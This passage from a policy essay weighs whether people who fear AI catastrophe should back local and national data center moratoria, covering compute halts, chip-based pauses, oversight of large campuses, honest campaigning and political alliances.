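Training and inference sites are less separate than this argument suggests. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, points out that current AI chips can either train or run any model, so a company can move them between the two jobs. A company without enough chips for its customers could take some from research, which would slow the development of new models, or turn customers away and lose revenue that would have paid for training. Bans on inference sites could therefore slow training indirectly,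 though a company determined to stay ahead would probably cut its customers' use first.

### What would a national halt do?

Masley says he could be "really wrong" if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls, a policy he thinks might be good. A national moratorium would stop a company from moving a rejected project to another state, and export controls would make it harder to send the chips to a data center abroad. Senator Sanders's moratorium bill includes both.

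Some opponents of a national halt agree that it would slow AI. Koopman and Frazier write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI," because computing power is the foundation of AI development. But they don't think a pause would buy time for safety, and they say it would let politicians ration progress.

In March 2026, a developer of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress from trends in computing power and research labor, used it to estimate how much a halt in the growth of computing power would delay AI. If the computing power for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI that could do all of an AI company's coding would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, the delay would be only about a year, because companies would already have most of the chips they needed. These results depend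 on a guess, informed by interviews and surveys, that ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. They also assume that growth never resumes, so they are of little use for judging a moratorium that lasts a year or two.

Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI object that companies could reach superintelligence in their existing data centers by improving their algorithms. But researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, and some improvements show their full benefit only at a large scale. Researchers at MIT found that replacing an older type of language model with a modern Transformer made small training runs about 6 times as efficient, and runs 30 times larger about 26 times as efficient. A researcher limited to small experiments could easily underestimate the value of such an improvement.

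A halt would have much less effect on other kinds of improvement. Developers can improve an existing model by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or a program that checks its work. In early tests, giving AI agents written guides to a task raised their success rate by about 16 percentage points. Testing these methods takes some computing power, but far less than training a leading model.

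Companies could also use a temporary halt to secure power plants and grid connections, then build quickly once construction became legal again. Progress might then speed up suddenly, leaving regulators and safety researchers less time to react than if it had been steady. A temporary halt would reduce the danger only if people used the extra time to make AI safer or to agree on rules.

Some supporters of a halt worry that it would let China take the lead. According to the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in June 2025, so this wouldn't happen immediately. But China could catch up during a long halt, or respond to a short one by investing more.

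Nat Purser, writing in Asterisk, calls a data center moratorium a "double-bank shot at AI safety" because it regulates buildings to limit computing power, which is in turn meant to pause the growth of AI's abilities. Governments have had some success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need rare materials, whereas data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber-optic cable and chips, most of which are common.

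Krueger's answer is to regulate the chips, which few companies can make. He and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. A country that stole or smuggled these chips couldn't use them to develop more advanced AI. The researchers think governments could also locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. Their plan would stop development but let people keep using AI, whereas local bans on inference sites could limit use while development continued. But a county could reject a data center much sooner, since the plan requires major governments to cooperate and manufacturers to redesign their products.

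Some people who fear catastrophe doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and worry that limiting computing power could push companies sooner toward approaches that might. If they are right about the models, companies' enormous spending on them is keeping money and researchers away from those approaches. Others who fear catastrophe reply that the alternatives would probably need the same chips, and that a government ban would discourage investment in advanced AI of every kind.

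### Why a few large sites are easier to oversee

People who want governments to monitor AI development have a further reason to be cautious about bans. Masley considers it lucky that training a leading model requires a small number of huge campuses, whose heat makes them hard to hide. Inspectors could visit a dozen campuses regularly. If companies spread the same computing power over hundreds of ordinary buildings, or put it in orbit, governments would find it harder to learn where training was happening.

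Some current restrictions apply only to large data centers, which could encourage companies to avoid them by building several smaller sites. New York's pause applies to data centers of 50 megawatts or more, and four Ohio communities banned those above 25 megawatts. Inference is easy to split up, because separate buildings can answer separate requests. Training is harder to split, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and distance slows the work. Size limits are therefore more likely to scatter inference than training, at least until companies get better at training across several sites.

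Pushing data centers abroad could weaken oversight, because American inspectors have no authority there. Masley isn't sure the move would be bad overall. Concentrating the world's most powerful AI in one country is also dangerous, since whoever controls that country would control the AI.

If Krueger is right that governments can track nearly all chips, the number and size of the buildings matter less, because inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to wherever companies installed them. No government does this for all AI chips today, so large campuses are still easier to monitor.

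### Can they support residents honestly?

People who fear catastrophe could help campaigns against data centers by repeating popular claims about water, including ones they know are misleading. Masley thinks this would be wrong even if it slowed AI. Because he is known for correcting such claims, people often ask why he doesn't go along with them for the sake of safety.

Masley answers with a thought experiment set in the 1930s. Someone who has just heard about the discovery of the neutron realizes that nuclear weapons may be possible within decades. No one, including him, knows exactly what the danger will be or how countries will respond. If he wins supporters with tricks, people with other theories have as much reason to do the same. Each group ends up defending its position, and society is less able to change course when the weapons arrive. Masley thinks advanced AI is similar, because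 anyone's specific predictions could easily be wrong and open debate is the best way to find the errors.

He also argues, on practical grounds, that listeners who catch AI safety advocates exaggerating about water have reason to dismiss their warning about extinction as well. The claim that AI could end civilization already sounds like science fiction, and listeners can't check it as easily as a claim about a bottle of water. Masley also worries that a movement that recruits with bad statistics will attract people who don't examine statistics, when reducing AI risk requires careful judgment under great uncertainty.

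Masley says that no AI safety group he knows of does this. PauseAI's page on the environment is at least a partial exception, because it overstates data centers' carbon emissions more than tenfold. But Masley mainly objects to claims that people know to be misleading, and nothing suggests that PauseAI knew the figure was wrong.

One of Masley's readers, who admires his commitment to honesty, doubted that it helps in public debate. The reader pointed out that critics invent stories about effective altruists even though effective altruists are generally committed to accuracy, so it is hard to show that they benefit from it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people take a group's warnings about AI less seriously after learning that it exaggerated about water. An experiment might find a large effect, but many advocacy groups have survived worse exaggerations.

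Supporters of an alliance can also avoid citing dubious numbers, because residents have accurate reasons to object to some data centers. These include the strain on Newton County's water supply, xAI's use of gas turbines in Memphis without air permits, and the risk of higher bills where power is scarce. To support these objections, an AI safety group could help residents get the records, hire an engineer or demand a public hearing.

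Local consent is a separate reason to support opposition, and it doesn't depend on showing that a data center would do harm. Someone can support a community's right to refuse a project while believing that it would use little water. The AI Now Institute cites a call by Honor the Earth, the Indigenous Environmental Network and another coalition for a three-year moratorium on data centers on tribal lands. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* recommends that officials use a moratorium to gather data, increase transparency and bring legislators, companies and residents together. This would also help residents make a better-informed decision.

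Masley would disagree with some of this. He thinks residents who knew the full costs and benefits would usually approve a data center, and he calls the politics behind the backlash "disturbingly illiberal". But his argument against misleading statistics doesn't apply to a campaign about unpermitted turbines.

Accurate claims can still give a false impression of a group's motives. If a group campaigns only about electricity bills when its real reason is fear of extinction, residents may reasonably feel used when they find out. The group can avoid this by saying at the start that it has another concern and that residents needn't share it.

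### Would an alliance help politically?

In June 2026, as voters in a Manhattan congressional primary decided whether to nominate Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, some AI safety supporters discussed whether to join the opposition to data centers. One argued that joining the millions of people who already oppose data centers would work better than praising data centers while asking those same people to support technical regulation. This supporter didn't consider a moratorium good policy but would accept parts of one in exchange for influence over its terms.

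The idea was to add AI safety clauses to measures that were likely to pass anyway. A county's data center ban could include a clause forbidding companies to release untested AI models there. A court might well strike the clause down, because counties don't usually regulate software, but the lawsuit would make people ask what an untested model is. A statewide ballot measure could present a similar clause to millions of voters. If people don't notice the clause, it does nothing for safety, and a company that gets it struck down may try to overturn the rest of the ban.

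Another supporter replied that most residents object to local effects, so a local ban gives them what they want. People who fear catastrophe worry about a global risk, he argued, and a ban could leave them worse off if the data center moves somewhere with weaker laws. He compared a ban to blocking a natural gas pipeline, which can reduce or increase emissions depending on whether people burn coal instead.

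A 2024 proposal called for campaigners for an AI slowdown to present AI development as a major climate problem, so that they could draw on the climate movement's audience and lobbying experience, and on technology companies' public climate commitments. The main attraction was that this could recruit people who doubt that AI will transform the world. Campaigners would only need to tell them about emissions, while defenders of AI would have to convince them that its benefits justified the emissions.

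The proposal relied on a projection that AI could need as much electricity by 2030 as the whole United States produced in 2024. The IEA now expects AI-focused data centers worldwide to use roughly a tenth of that in 2030. This makes AI a smaller climate problem than the proposal assumed, and makes the climate argument easier for AI's defenders to answer.

One critic thought the projection seemed plausible but doubted that the plan would work. If advanced AI became valuable enough to use that much electricity, the critic argued, governments would put national security and economic growth ahead of climate objections, as they often have before. AI companies could also argue that advanced AI would speed up the development of clean energy, which might convince people who care only about the climate. And climate activists might resent allies who seemed to care little about the climate.

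The same critic's first objection was that an alliance with the climate movement would make AI safety a Democratic cause. Another AI safety supporter raised a related objection when Sanders announced his moratorium bill in 2026. He shared the concerns about extinction in Sanders's speech but expected the public to see the bill as left-wing environmentalism, because many people already associated data centers with water use. He thought opponents of regulation could then dismiss any later proposal to control AI development on the same grounds. The best outcome, in his view, was for the bill to make a pause seem like a normal subject for Congress and then fail.

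Events since then have only partly supported him. Data center moratoria haven't become a one-party cause. Krueger notes that Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, called for a moratorium and won reelection. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) describes a July poll in which 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community, with agreement among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Moratoria also have critics on the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that raises serious concerns about equity. But Sanders's bill combines a moratorium with union jobs and shared corporate wealth, which few Republicans want, so the worry still applies to that bill. Groups that fear catastrophe could support a bipartisan state measure without endorsing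 Sanders's bill.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Krueger cites the bill, and polls showing support for a pause, to argue that the midterms were about AI itself. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because most people who oppose a local data center don't mention AI when pollsters ask why. Still, a politician who led on data centers went on to propose what many people who fear catastrophe want, though warnings from Anthropic's staff that month probably contributed too.

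### Would the allies stay?

An alliance over data centers could end as soon as companies solve the problems that residents care about, even though the companies could still train dangerous models there. Governments are already negotiating terms. Truth on the Market reports that Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has offered faster permits and tax incentives to developers who meet state standards, and that the state House voted 134 to 68 in June to write those standards into law. Governor Hochul has proposed a fund that would require large data centers to invest in the power grid, according to Fortune (2026). Many residents would have little left to oppose if a data center used clean power and recycled its water, and others might accept a tax rebate, as many people in the University of Virginia's survey said they would.

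Some environmentalists would probably stay, because they object to AI itself as well as its footprint. In November the environmental website Resilience proposed a "Limits to AI Act" that would go further than a moratorium. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) describes the act's purpose as limiting the threats AI poses to "humanity and the natural world". Clean electricity wouldn't satisfy people who want that. But they may be a small minority of data center opponents, and some of them would leave if a safety law let companies keep building once their models passed a test.

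A temporary alliance with residents who oppose data centers can be useful if it produces something lasting, such as a law that creates an inspection agency. The law would remain in force after residents lost interest, but a promise to cooperate later would not. People who fear catastrophe therefore have a reason to ask for safety provisions early, while residents still need their help.

### Facts and values

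Much of this dispute is about facts. Masley and the supporters of an alliance disagree about where companies will build, how much a shortage of computing power would slow training, whether data center opponents will go on to support safety rules, and whether a movement loses credibility when it uses bad statistics. Two people with the same values could reach opposite conclusions if one believed a ban would delay dangerous AI by hours and the other believed it would delay it by years.

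Even with better evidence, people could still disagree about what a delay is worth. Some people who expect AI to end human control compare a delay to remission from cancer, in which every extra year is precious even if the disease returns. Others give more weight to the medical treatments and income that people would lose while they waited. Smith thinks that limiting the resources devoted to AI would be good in the long run, but that nearly universal bans would badly damage the American economy in the short run. Readers who agree with him on both points could still disagree about whether to accept the damage.

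People also disagree about what they owe to others in a campaign. Some value honesty because it protects a movement's reputation, so evidence that exaggeration worked would change their minds. Others would refuse to mislead residents even if doing so would slow AI by a decade. A similar question about local consent is whether a town may refuse a data center because its residents dislike AI, even if the building wouldn't harm them and would benefit people elsewhere.
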